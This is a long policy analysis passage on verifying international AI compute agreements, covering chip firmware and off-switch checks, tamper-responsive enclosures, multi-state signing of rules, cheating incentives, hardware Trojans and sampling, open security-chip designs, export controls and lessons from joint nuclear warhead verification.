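To check that a chip has no remote off switch, its owner can first disconnect it from the network, restart it several times and run it for longer than any licence is likely to last. If the chip keeps working, it does not need regular permission to run. This test would miss a timer set for next year, so the owner also needs the firmware's source code. The owner's engineers can search the code for every instruction that halts the chip, slows it or cuts its links, and for any use of the clock except to date reports. An attestation can then show that the chip is running the version they read, but only a physical audit can show that the silicon matches its published design.

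The owner can also restrict what reaches the chip by using a data diode, a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Petrie and Aarne suggest using diodes to bring licences into a data centre without letting any data out. For a reporting-only chip, the owner would reverse the diode so that reports could leave but no data could enter.

The chip would still have to receive the verifier's challenge, the random number that proves a report is fresh. Staff could carry it in on a disk, but a hidden circuit might treat one particular number as a command to stop. The owner's state could prevent this by hashing the verifier's number together with a random number of its own and giving the chip only the result, which the verifier could not choose in advance. Once the verifier learned the state's number, it could still check that the report was fresh, because nobody could have calculated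 the hash before the verifier sent its number.

These checks would be worth little if someone else controlled the updates. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that new firmware could add operating licences to existing AI chips within a year. The chips would need to verify firmware signatures, block a return to older versions and have secure memory that survives a loss of power. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has all three features. If owners had to install whatever firmware the maker signed, the maker could therefore add an off switch years after the sale. CNAS proposed a similar mechanism in 2024, a security module that would block any chip whose firmware was out of date.

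Reporting does not require forced updates. Petrie and Aarne point out that each attestation shows which version of the rules it refers to, so owners can choose when to update and the verifier can decide which versions to accept. A treaty could require both states to sign any change to the counter and let the existing version run indefinitely. Changes to the AI chip's main firmware would also have to require the owner's consent, because the maker could otherwise put a licence check there.

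These designs would make repairs slower. If researchers found a flaw that let owners falsify their counts, the verifier could not force anyone to fix it, and a state that was exploiting the flaw would have little reason to hurry. The treaty could set a date after which the verifier would reject reports from the old firmware, but the counts would be doubtful until then. If the flaw exposed the owner's data, the owner would want it fixed at once, but its experts would still have to read the new code and both governments would have to sign it. Aarne and Petrie add that if chips cannot return to older firmware, a state has a reason to delay updating, because it could wait until the others had updated and then be the only one still able to break the new rules.

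### Chips that react to tampering

A chip with no off command may still destroy itself if its enclosure detects an intrusion. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip, tiny one-time switches that permanently alter its circuits, and a reactive material that burns its surface. They consider these measures necessary only when a state makes promises about how it will use chips in the future, because without them the state could break open the enclosure and remove the limit on the chip's use.

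Petrie and colleagues would separate the sensors and the destruction mechanism from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them by remote command. The sensors must still respond to physical conditions, which may include temperature, voltage, radiation and the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's wall, depending on the design. If one chip in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, the 25,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples would lose 25 chips a year, which an owner might tolerate. A cooling failure or power surge would be far worse because it could set off thousands of enclosures at once. An enemy that could cause one deliberately, perhaps by hacking the cooling system, could disable the chips even though the firmware contains no off switch.

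If the enclosure erased only the signing key, the chip could go on computing but could not sign reports until someone certified a new key. If only the verifier could certify keys, it could make an honest state look non-compliant by refusing. Requiring both states to certify the key would leave the same problem, so the treaty would need a deadline for replacing keys and an allowance for chips awaiting inspection. The owner could wipe a chip's memory and send the chip to an agreed site for inspection, which would keep the data centre's location secret. If the enclosure destroyed the chip instead, the owner could only claim a replacement.

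Some enclosures need no active response because they derive the signing key from physical irregularities in their own walls, so drilling a hole changes the key. This works without a battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. That standard also helps a state afraid of losing its chips, because a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of a disabled chip.

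### Rules that several states must sign

Aarne and Petrie have worked out in most detail how states might share control of chips that enforce rules. For example, a chip might block training above a certain compute threshold unless the model passed safety checks. Their basic scheme works as follows:

1. The participants choose a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, and the manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in every guarantee processor.
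2. All the approvers must sign a new set of rules before any chip will accept it, so each of them has a veto.
3. Each set of rules has an expiry date. The first versions might last one month so that engineers could quickly fix errors, and later ones three months or more.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.
5. If they do not, the chips lock or return to a more restrictive baseline ruleset.

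The vetoes protect a state from rules aimed at it. Under a voting system, a large enough majority could pass a rule that slowed only the chips or models one country used. If a change needed seven of ten votes, a state would need four votes to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. The drawback is that the approver least worried about a danger decides whether the rules address it.

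Most of the danger to owners comes from the expiry date. An approver could refuse to extend the rules until it won concessions, although this would normally stop its own chips too. If it had secretly found a way round the rules on its own chips, it could stop everyone else's while its own kept running. Letting any single approver extend the rules would remove this threat, but a state could then agree publicly to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for a hidden data centre. Requiring a majority would make that harder, but with only two approvers a majority means both, and with three, any two could block the extension.

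Aarne and Petrie suggest making each approver sign with a device that numbers its signatures and will not produce two that conflict. They leave the details to future research. Chips could also attest to the version they are running, but a government could hide chips in a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit.

The baseline ruleset would limit the harm if the rules expired. It would always allow small clusters with slow outside links, and perhaps specific tasks that the approvers had permanently declared safe, such as serving users with a particular model. A country could then keep its AI services running and would lose only the ability to train large models. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept even that loss indefinitely. A baseline is also hard to design, because it must allow enough to protect owners without making the rules ineffective. Engineers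 could not fix a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation, and a permanent approval would stand even if the approved model later proved dangerous.

The scheme would no longer let a foreign country stop chips if updates could only loosen the rules (a ratchet) and owners could choose whether to install each one. Negotiators would have to start with strict rules and could not tighten them if smaller training runs later became dangerous.

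Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which each owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and cannot undo the lock early. The two states make matching commitments, perhaps on part of their fleets at a time, and renew them before they expire. If a commitment expires, the chip keeps working without the rule, so a foreign state gains nothing by withholding a signature. A state that fails to renew on time also gives its rival some warning.

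### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two rival states would keep such agreements. Each side values a working agreement at 1. If one side cheats and the other finds out, both abandon the agreement and race. The model has three quantities:

- W is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for the agreement.
- p is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
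- q is the probability that the side that cheated first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. Cheating is therefore worth W × (1 − p) × q on average, and neither side gains from it as long as

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider a W of at most 1.5 and a p of at least 0.1 reasonable, partly because the median machine-learning researcher in a 2023 survey gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. If W is 1.5 and p is 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if q, the chance of winning, is above 0.74, or odds of about three to one. If W is 2 and p is still 0.1, that threshold falls to 0.56. Once p exceeds 1 − 1/W, which is one third when W is 1.5, cheating is not worthwhile even if winning is certain. Aarne and Petrie give this last threshold as 1/W, but that agrees with their own inequality only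 when W is 2.

The inequality also applies to a state's decision to join an agreement. With W at 1.5, a leading state that gave itself an 80 per cent chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if its rival offered concessions. The model probably makes agreements look too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, and a state that much prefers defeat to extinction has more reason to gamble on winning.

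Reporting-only and enforced agreements differ mainly in q. Under a reporting-only agreement, the victim of a breach has working chips and can start racing as soon as it learns of the breach, so q may stay close to one half. Under an enforced agreement, a state might secretly find a flaw that unlocks all its chips. Its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheating state could block any rule change by withholding its signature. If that raised q from 0.6 to 0.8, the value of cheating at W = 1.5 and p = 0.1 would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and the agreement would no longer hold. Both values of q are illustrative, and the model leaves out the difficulty of finding such a flaw, which is the main strength of enforcement. Even so, Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting-only agreements would probably be more stable.

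They make an exception for a breach that could bring decisive victory within hours, before anyone could respond, though in 2025 they did not find such a breach plausible. They also accept that a reporting-only agreement could collapse more suddenly, because both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready for whatever the agreement had banned.

### A mutual power to disable

Supporters of enforcement object that a signed report cannot stop anyone. A state could leave a reporting-only agreement at any moment with all its chips running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares verification to a tax audit, which comes after the event, and a built-in limit to tax that an employer withholds before paying wages. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime,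 and they include preventing escape from that regime in the task. Reports alone do not prevent escape, and they cannot show whether chips that a government says it has lost are out of use. A licensing authority could refuse to license the missing chips.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's computing by withholding licences. They would expect states to use it rarely. It would give the trailing state some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare it to the proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, but consider withholding a licence less likely to set off a conflict.

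China might find this somewhat attractive, since American developers are ahead and the veto would give Beijing a hold over them. But each country's data centres would depend on the other's signatures. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could shut down its rival's without fear of retaliation in kind, so the deterrent would fail when it mattered most. It would also weaken as chips left the system. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state with its own chip industry could gradually escape enforced rules by making chips without guarantee processors, and China's industry is growing.

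*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the parties cannot halt one another's development. States would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, and one that felt trapped could easily break the agreement. Finke would therefore let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. The cluster in the earlier examples would take almost as long, 116 days, to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The notice period would give rivals time to respond to an open withdrawal, but a state could still cheat without giving notice.

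The alternative to an off switch is to deter cheating with the threat that the other side will resume its own development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models when that threat is enough. Two countries pause AI development, and each monitors the other for secret progress. The threat works only if the victim can respond before the cheat gains a decisive lead. In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind. If it began a secret effort at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stayed paused. Computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, so an effort begun in month 24 would need only 5.7 months.

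As the time to respond shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan presents the figures as a scenario, not a forecast, and counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes.

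Gan's result supports reciprocal withdrawal, but only for a limited time unless the agreement also slows the growth of computing power or makes monitoring cheaper. It also gives the verifier a reason to want frequent reports, because with quarterly totals a breach could go unnoticed for three of those 6.9 months. Weekly totals would reveal a breach sooner but would also expose the timing of the owner's projects.

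## Open designs and joint audits of the chip

A state can rule out an off switch or a hidden transmitter only if it knows what circuits a chip contains. Publishing the design lets the state's engineers check for either, but the finished chip could differ from the published design because several companies work on turning the design files into silicon.

### From source code to the installed chip

Engineers describe a chip's logic in a hardware description language, which resembles ordinary program code. Software converts the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which gives the shapes in each layer of the chip. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes the usual production steps. The design's owner may pass the code or netlist to an outside design house, which produces the layout. The foundry uses the layout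 to make masks, the stencils used to print each layer onto silicon. Other companies often package the chips and mount them in servers.

Someone could add a hardware Trojan at any of these steps. The German study *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (Cyberagentur, 2026) treats the design's owner, the design house and the foundry as separate attackers. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, provides a method for analysing what several of them could do together. Rival states should assume such collusion, because a government can give orders to every company on its territory.

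| Stage | What publication lets a state do | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read it, test it and prove parts of it correct | Flaws that reviewers miss; the designer's reasons |
| Layout | Repeat the conversion from code and compare | Data that the foundry keeps confidential |
| Manufacture | Compare a scanned chip with the design | Chips that nobody scanned |
| Firmware | Compile the code and calculate the expected hash | Whether the chip reports its own hash honestly |
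| Installed chip | Know what the chip ought to do | Swapped or altered chips; false connections to the AI chip |

Repeating the conversion from code to layout is difficult. Design software may give a different result each time, and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). A state can instead work backwards from a finished chip. Technicians strip off one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit from the pictures. The chip industry already does this to investigate faults and settle patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer, and by examining only the root of trust.

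The first firmware that a chip loads measures itself, so a malicious version could report the hash that the verifier expects. Inspectors would therefore have to read that firmware directly from the memory of sampled chips.

A published root of trust might also be a decoy, present on the chip but not properly connected to the circuits around it. To rule this out, inspectors need to see part of the AI chip's own wiring, which makers normally keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm the makers less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs.

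### OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4

Three open projects already provide parts of what a guarantee processor would need. One, OpenTitan, is a complete security chip. Google and several partners began the project in 2019, and the British non-profit lowRISC manages it. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton began manufacturing the chip for sale in 2025, and its first announced use is in Google's Chromebook laptops. Anyone can read the chip's logic, but commercial versions also contain suppliers' memory and analogue circuits, and their layout depends on confidential foundry data, so the public cannot check the whole chip against published files.

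Caliptra is a root of trust that chip designers can build into a larger data-centre processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it in 2022 and released version 1.0 in 2024. Version 2 added signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Caliptra checks a chip's firmware and signs attestations about it, so it could sign a compute report, but it does not count operations. A Chinese reviewer would start from the fact that all four founders are American companies.

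The third project, seL4, is software, the core of an operating system. It is small enough that its Australian developers could prove mathematically in 2009 that the code does what its specification requires. A foundation has maintained it since 2020, and the Chinese carmaker NIO uses it in its vehicles. China's industry will evidently adopt foreign code that it can inspect, at least for cars. However, the proof assumes that the processor works correctly, so it does not protect against a Trojan in the hardware.

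Aarne and Petrie consider all three promising, but note that such efforts usually have few resources. Open designs do attract scrutiny, however. An expert told Baker and colleagues that one hardware security laboratory does "90%" of its attack testing on open designs because they are easier to study. Flaws in proprietary security hardware show why outside testing matters. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's roots of trust and related features.

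### Numbers that nobody explained

A reviewer can understand every line of a design and still not know why the designer chose it. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST approved in 2006, is the best-known example. It uses two public values, P and Q, from the same kind of mathematical system as the signatures explained earlier, and works roughly as follows:

1. The generator holds a secret number s.
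2. It outputs most of the digits of Q^s as its random number.
3. It calculates its next secret from P^s.

Anyone who knows a number e for which P = Q^e can raise the output to the power e, which gives the next secret, (Q^s)^e = P^s, and then predict everything that follows. Guessing the missing digits takes only about 65,000 attempts. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. The standard did not explain where P and Q came from, and nobody could tell from the values whether whoever chose them knew e.

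Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the National Security Agency (NSA) had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Aarne and Petrie still describe the agency's intent as speculation. In 2015 the American company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that an intruder had exploited the weakness by replacing Q with a different value.

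A treaty chip could contain the same kind of trap. The scheme described earlier for proving a compute total uses two public values, g and h, and is sound only if nobody knows which power of g equals h. If a Chinese designer chose the values and knew that power, China could produce a valid proof that its total was under the limit even when it wasn't.

Designers often try to reassure people by deriving such values from the hash of a starting number, or seed. A designer can't choose a value and work backwards to a seed that produces it. But a designer who knew of a rare weakness could keep trying seeds until one produced a value with that weakness, so the seed needs an explanation too. The NSA did not explain the seeds for a set of elliptic curves that NIST put into a signature standard in 2000. Those curves became some of the most widely used in the world, and some cryptographers suspected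 a backdoor.

People searched for a joke phrase behind the seeds of the NIST elliptic curves because an NSA employee remembered one. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer. In October 2026 the American AI company Anthropic reported, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its models had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, which makes a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

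The seeds had attracted suspicion for years because the NSA never explained how it had chosen them. Two states could easily avoid such suspicion by generating a seed together. Each would pick a random number and send the other a hash of it. Once both hashes had arrived, they would reveal the numbers and hash them together to make the seed. The exchanged hashes would prevent either state from changing its number after seeing the other's.

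This works for numbers but not for other design decisions, such as where to put the sensors in a secure enclosure. Takshashila's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024) says that few chip backdoors have been documented partly because a designer can disguise one as an accidental flaw. A state that found a weak spot in its rival's enclosure could not tell whether it was sabotage or poor engineering.

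### Review, joint design or duplicates

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to arrive at hardware that both rivals would accept. Reviewing an existing design is likely to be the quickest and cheapest. It suits logic and firmware, which reviewers can check mathematically after the design is finished. Commercial security circuits are poor candidates because their makers built them to resist weaker attackers, hurried them to market and tied them closely to other proprietary parts. OpenTitan avoids most of these problems. Reviewers would still need a reason for every design choice, and the people who made older choices may have left or forgotten why.

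In a joint design, engineers from both states would start from scratch and justify each decision as they made it. An engineer who wanted a particular weakness would have to defend it against the alternatives in front of rivals. Aarne and Petrie think this route matters most for the enclosure, where there is less established science. They don't estimate how long a joint design would take. It would certainly need the most cooperation, and the engineers would learn something about how the other side attacks and defends hardware.

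States that cannot cooperate that closely could use duplicates. Applied to a compute counter, the idea could work like this:

1. An American and a Chinese processor receive the same signals from the AI chip, and each counts the operations.
2. Each processor signs its count with its own key.
3. A simple circuit compares the two counts and releases the report only if they match.
4. The verifier accepts a report only if it carries both signatures.

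A cheat would have to compromise both processors to falsify a count, including the one the rival made. Each state could also use its own national signature standard, so neither would have to rely on the other's cryptography. However, the comparison does not cover the signatures, because the two keys produce different ones. The foreign processor could therefore hide data in its signature unless the processors used a signing method that allows only one valid signature per message.

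If two processors give different counts, nobody can tell from the counts alone which is wrong. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting a count that two agree on. They also warn that each extra processor could increase the risk of sabotage, because one compromised part might stop the AI chip. In a reporting-only design, a disagreement should block the report and leave the chip running. But an American processor rigged to cause mismatches could make China miss its reports and appear to be in breach, so the treaty would need a procedure for repeated mismatches.

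Duplicates still require some joint trust, because someone has to build the comparison circuit and protect it from tampering. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting enclosures from different blocs. In their example, duplication might raise security costs from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the two blocs were not colluding.

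Another possibility is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's chips. An American manufacturer would want an enclosure that China could not open, and it could not exploit a weakness it had left in the enclosure because it would have no access to the chips inside. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs swap guarantee processors as well, because one bloc could restrict the other's chips through a deliberate flaw in the operating-licence function. A processor that only reports has no such function, so their example would not apply, but China would still have to worry about what information an American processor could access.

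### Production oversight

Once two states agree on a design, they need evidence that the factory is making it. Aarne and Petrie would have an international body, the states themselves or both supervise production, with at least these measures:

- **Inspectors and cameras.** A representative of each major bloc would be present at every site, and the factory would control access and check its staff for links to intelligence agencies.
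- **Locked equipment.** Some machines would produce only the agreed design unless the international body authorised a change.
- **Independent testing.** An organisation other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and a random draw would decide which laboratory tested which chips.
- **Random allocation.** Buyers would receive a random mixture of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy an altered batch.
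- **Destructive sampling.** Inspectors would select perhaps one finished device in 1,000, test its behaviour, try to break into it and photograph the layers of some of the sampled chips.

They would also let security researchers obtain random samples and would pay authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt the process. The procedures would be public. Secrecy would add little protection because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know the procedures anyway.

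Random allocation greatly hinders a company that cheats alone. If 1,000 of a million devices are altered, a buyer of 25,000 will receive only about 25 of them. It hinders a state less, because the government could later collect the altered devices from all its companies. Inspectors would therefore have to sample installed chips as well as new ones, which requires a register of who owns each device. For a state that wants to hide its data centres, sending randomly chosen chips to an agreed site would be less intrusive than admitting inspectors, but the state could then substitute good chips for altered ones.

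### What sampling can catch

Let p be the share of devices that inspectors examine and n the number of altered devices. Each altered device escapes selection with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of selecting at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie mislabel this as the probability of selecting none, but they then use it correctly. The table gives the results for two sampling rates.

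| Altered devices | Chance of selecting at least one, testing 1 in 1,000 | Testing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Above 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Above 99.99% |

Whether a 63 per cent chance is enough depends on how many altered devices a violation requires. To hide half the work of the 25,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples, a state might have to alter 12,500 counters. Testing one in 1,000 would then have a more than 99.999 per cent chance of including at least one altered counter. Illegally running or adjusting an existing model might take only a few altered devices. Copying a powerful model out of protected hardware may take just one, according to Aarne and Petrie.

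The owner also fears that a single processor with a hidden function could send out an encryption key. Inspectors would need to destroy 95 per cent of production to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single altered device. Sampling can therefore protect a compute total much better than it can protect a secret. To protect secrets, the owner has to rely on restricting what leaves the building, with short reports and a relay that checks their format.

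The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise an altered device when they examine it. If they cannot see a particular change, checking more samples will not help. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner and colleagues tested how well the method works on real chips. One team made small changes to the design files of four chips, and the other compared the files with electron microscope images of the silicon. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the newest chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. The others used 40-, 65- and 90-nanometre processes. Leading AI chips use far finer processes than any of these.

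Designers can also try to make changes difficult, for example by leaving a foundry little room to add anything. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) measured how well such defences worked against four kinds of Trojan in more than 60 layouts of three open-source designs. It found that every defence then available left the chip vulnerable, and some left it completely vulnerable. Making the designs public did not by itself keep a foundry from altering them.

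The most recent survey, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), follows the possible attacks from design through manufacture and also finds that no single countermeasure gives sufficient protection. It recommends combining several and applying the strictest checks to the chips where an attack would do the most harm. In a treaty, those would be the guarantee processors. It also recommends that neutral third parties do the checking and that manufacturers share data in ways that protect their secrets. Finding a party that both rivals accept as neutral may be the hardest part.

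### The case against mutually trusted silicon

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya (2026) urges the field to give very low priority to general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya would have each state distrust any chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspection.

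The draft gives several reasons. Researchers have demonstrated a Trojan that adds no logic gates and leaves the layout unchanged, so comparing the chip with its published design might not reveal it. A chip also depends on other chips around it, such as the signal processors that turn light from a cable into bits, and a state would have to secure those too. Even for its own use, a government needs years and expensive factories to build a supply chain that it trusts. After three decades of work on nuclear verification, researchers still have only extremely simple chips that both sides could accept. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

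In Cankaya's proposal, each state trusts only its own processors. The states compare the processors' results and jointly inspect only simple optical parts and enclosures. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plainer account of the proposal, argues that this fits what governments already do, because each side in the nuclear talks felt safe enough relying on its own domestic chips. The proposal is similar to duplicate guarantee processors, but places the processors outside the AI chip.

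The hardest Trojans to detect may be easier to find than Cankaya suggests. Sugawara and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can detect dopant-level changes with suitable techniques. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that stripping selected parts of a chip may expose subtle Trojans. In the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, a reader suggested that tests of the chip's output would catch the example Trojan. That may be too optimistic, since the Trojan's creators reported that its output passed the standard statistical tests.

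Cankaya's own account of deterrence also weakens the argument. Cankaya assumes in the draft that a state wants to cheat without getting caught, so random checks can deter it without finding every violation. The same reasoning applies to a factory that would have to alter thousands of counters, and it fits Ansari's recommended standard of tamper evidence. This reasoning addresses the verifier's worry about false totals but not an owner's fear of a single spying chip, so Cankaya's refusal to trust foreign silicon makes more sense for the owner.

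Baker and colleagues respond by describing six largely separate layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. To cheat, a state would have to defeat all the layers in use at the same time. They agree with Cankaya that features inside AI chips face severe problems, because the same chip has to be both fast and secure, and the verifier may not trust its designer or its maker. They add that mistakes could be expensive, since Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But they would keep on-chip features as one layer, because these could eventually give the most precise results.

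A small, separate guarantee processor would avoid much of that cost, because a flaw would require replacing only that processor, not the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne argue that it can be simpler than an AI chip, with less emphasis on speed, and that its makers could publish the design without revealing trade secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also recommends narrow-purpose verification hardware, together with a data centre that both sides have verified, and describes such a scheme as possible within a few years of serious effort.

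Manufacturing the processor with an older process would make it easier to audit. The experiment by Puschner and colleagues suggests that the larger features of older processes are easier to photograph. Both the United States and China have factories that could make such a chip. Some foundries, including SkyWater in the United States, have published the data for a 130-nanometre process, so engineers could release the entire layout, not just the logic. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using FPGAs, chips made of repeated blocks that the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure may be easier to check, and using different configurations with the same function would make many Trojans impractical.

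An older process would limit what the processor could do. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip. It would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power, far more than a simple 130-nanometre chip could provide. An operation counter needs much less, so it is closer to the very simple chips that nuclear researchers managed to build.

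But even a small counter that worked perfectly would sign a false total if the AI chip's designer arranged for some operations to send it no signal. The verifier would have to examine the relevant wiring in a sample of AI chips or compare the totals with power readings. Ansari adds that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, whereas counting blocks spread across a chip would provide redundancy. Neither approach would reveal chips that a state had never declared. When a reader objected that the proposal still needs chip tracking that both sides trust, Cankaya called this an important problem outside the draft's scope.

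### Export controls on joint design

Engineers building such a processor together would also have to comply with trade law. American export rules generally do not apply to technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. Huawei can therefore study OpenTitan's public code, although the United States put the company on its trade blacklist in 2019. The exemption also covers drafts that authors send to foreign colleagues if they intend to publish them. Engineers may have to notify the government if they publish encryption code that uses non-standard methods, as a new joint design might.

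Private collaboration is much harder. Under American law, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese engineer counts as an export, even if the conversation takes place in California. Engineers would probably need a licence to discuss the unpublished wiring of an advanced AI chip, which they must examine to rule out a decoy. A guarantee processor made on an older process would face looser rules, but many of the obvious Chinese partners, including Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads, are on the blacklist. American rules also limit the help that citizens can give to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. An inspector might not break these rules by watching, but could by helping to find the cause of faulty chips.

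A partial exemption covers companies that write technical standards together, even when some participants are on the blacklist. It applies to less sensitive technology and some encryption, so it might allow work on the format of a signed report but not on the internals of an AI chip.

Since 2020, China's own list of restricted technologies has included methods for designing cryptographic chips, so Chinese engineers might need a licence to contribute to a root of trust.

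Under American law, publishing each step as it is finished is the safest route, and it also produces the record of reasons that was missing for the NIST seeds. But the exemption for published work is a policy that Washington could narrow. OpenTitan and Caliptra both use processor cores based on RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor executes. Its governing organisation moved to Switzerland in 2020 to protect itself from trade disputes, and in 2023 some members of Congress called for limits on American cooperation with China on the standard.

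Governments could license the joint work when they signed a treaty. Export controls do the most harm before then, because engineers from both countries would need to build and attack prototypes so that negotiators knew what they could rely on.

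## Verification devices built jointly by nuclear rivals

Engineers from rival states have built prototypes together, though not for AI. American and Russian weapons laboratories spent about a decade on a device for inspecting plutonium. From 2007, Britain and Norway developed another, mainly to learn how two countries could trust the same equipment, but no treaty has used either device.

### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

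*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that most nuclear arms treaties have verified the dismantling of missiles, bombers and other delivery systems, leaving large stockpiles of surplus warheads. A treaty on the warheads themselves would require inspectors to confirm that each object a state gave up was a real warhead, because the state could otherwise dismantle fakes and keep its weapons.

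Every warhead contains radioactive material, so inspectors could identify one by its gamma rays and neutrons. But the gamma rays also depend on the material's isotopes, mass and shape, so an expert with a full measurement could work out parts of the design. Governments treat these details as military secrets. Many also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing them (*Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, 2026). New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. It allowed inspectors only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear (*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, 2024).

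An information barrier is meant to let inspectors check a warhead without seeing the measurement. The host, which owns the warhead and corresponds to the prover in an AI agreement, places the object in front of a radiation detector. A computer in a sealed enclosure compares the detector's data with criteria that both sides have agreed on. Only the result leaves the enclosure, usually as a green or red light.

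The host must be sure that the device cannot leak the data, even if it breaks down. The inspector must be sure that the light depends on a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to turn it green. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) call the host's check "certification" and the inspector's check "authentication".

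The host and the inspector both need to check the device, and each one's check makes the other's harder. If the inspector supplies the device, the host will want to examine it in private, and the inspector must then make sure the host has not altered it. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), a host that rejects the device might not explain why, or even give it back. After a measurement, the inspector may want to take the device apart, but by then it has processed the host's secrets.

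The agreed criteria can be a list of attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Negotiators have to set these loosely to avoid revealing secrets, which makes it easier for a fake to pass. The device can instead compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead the inspector already believes is genuine, perhaps because inspectors picked it at random from a missile. A template is harder to fool, but it contains the secret and someone has to store it.

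### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to monitor material that the two states had removed from their weapons programmes, without its inspectors learning anything classified. Their experts settled on checking whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed threshold. The initiative ended in 2002, before they had worked out a method for uranium.

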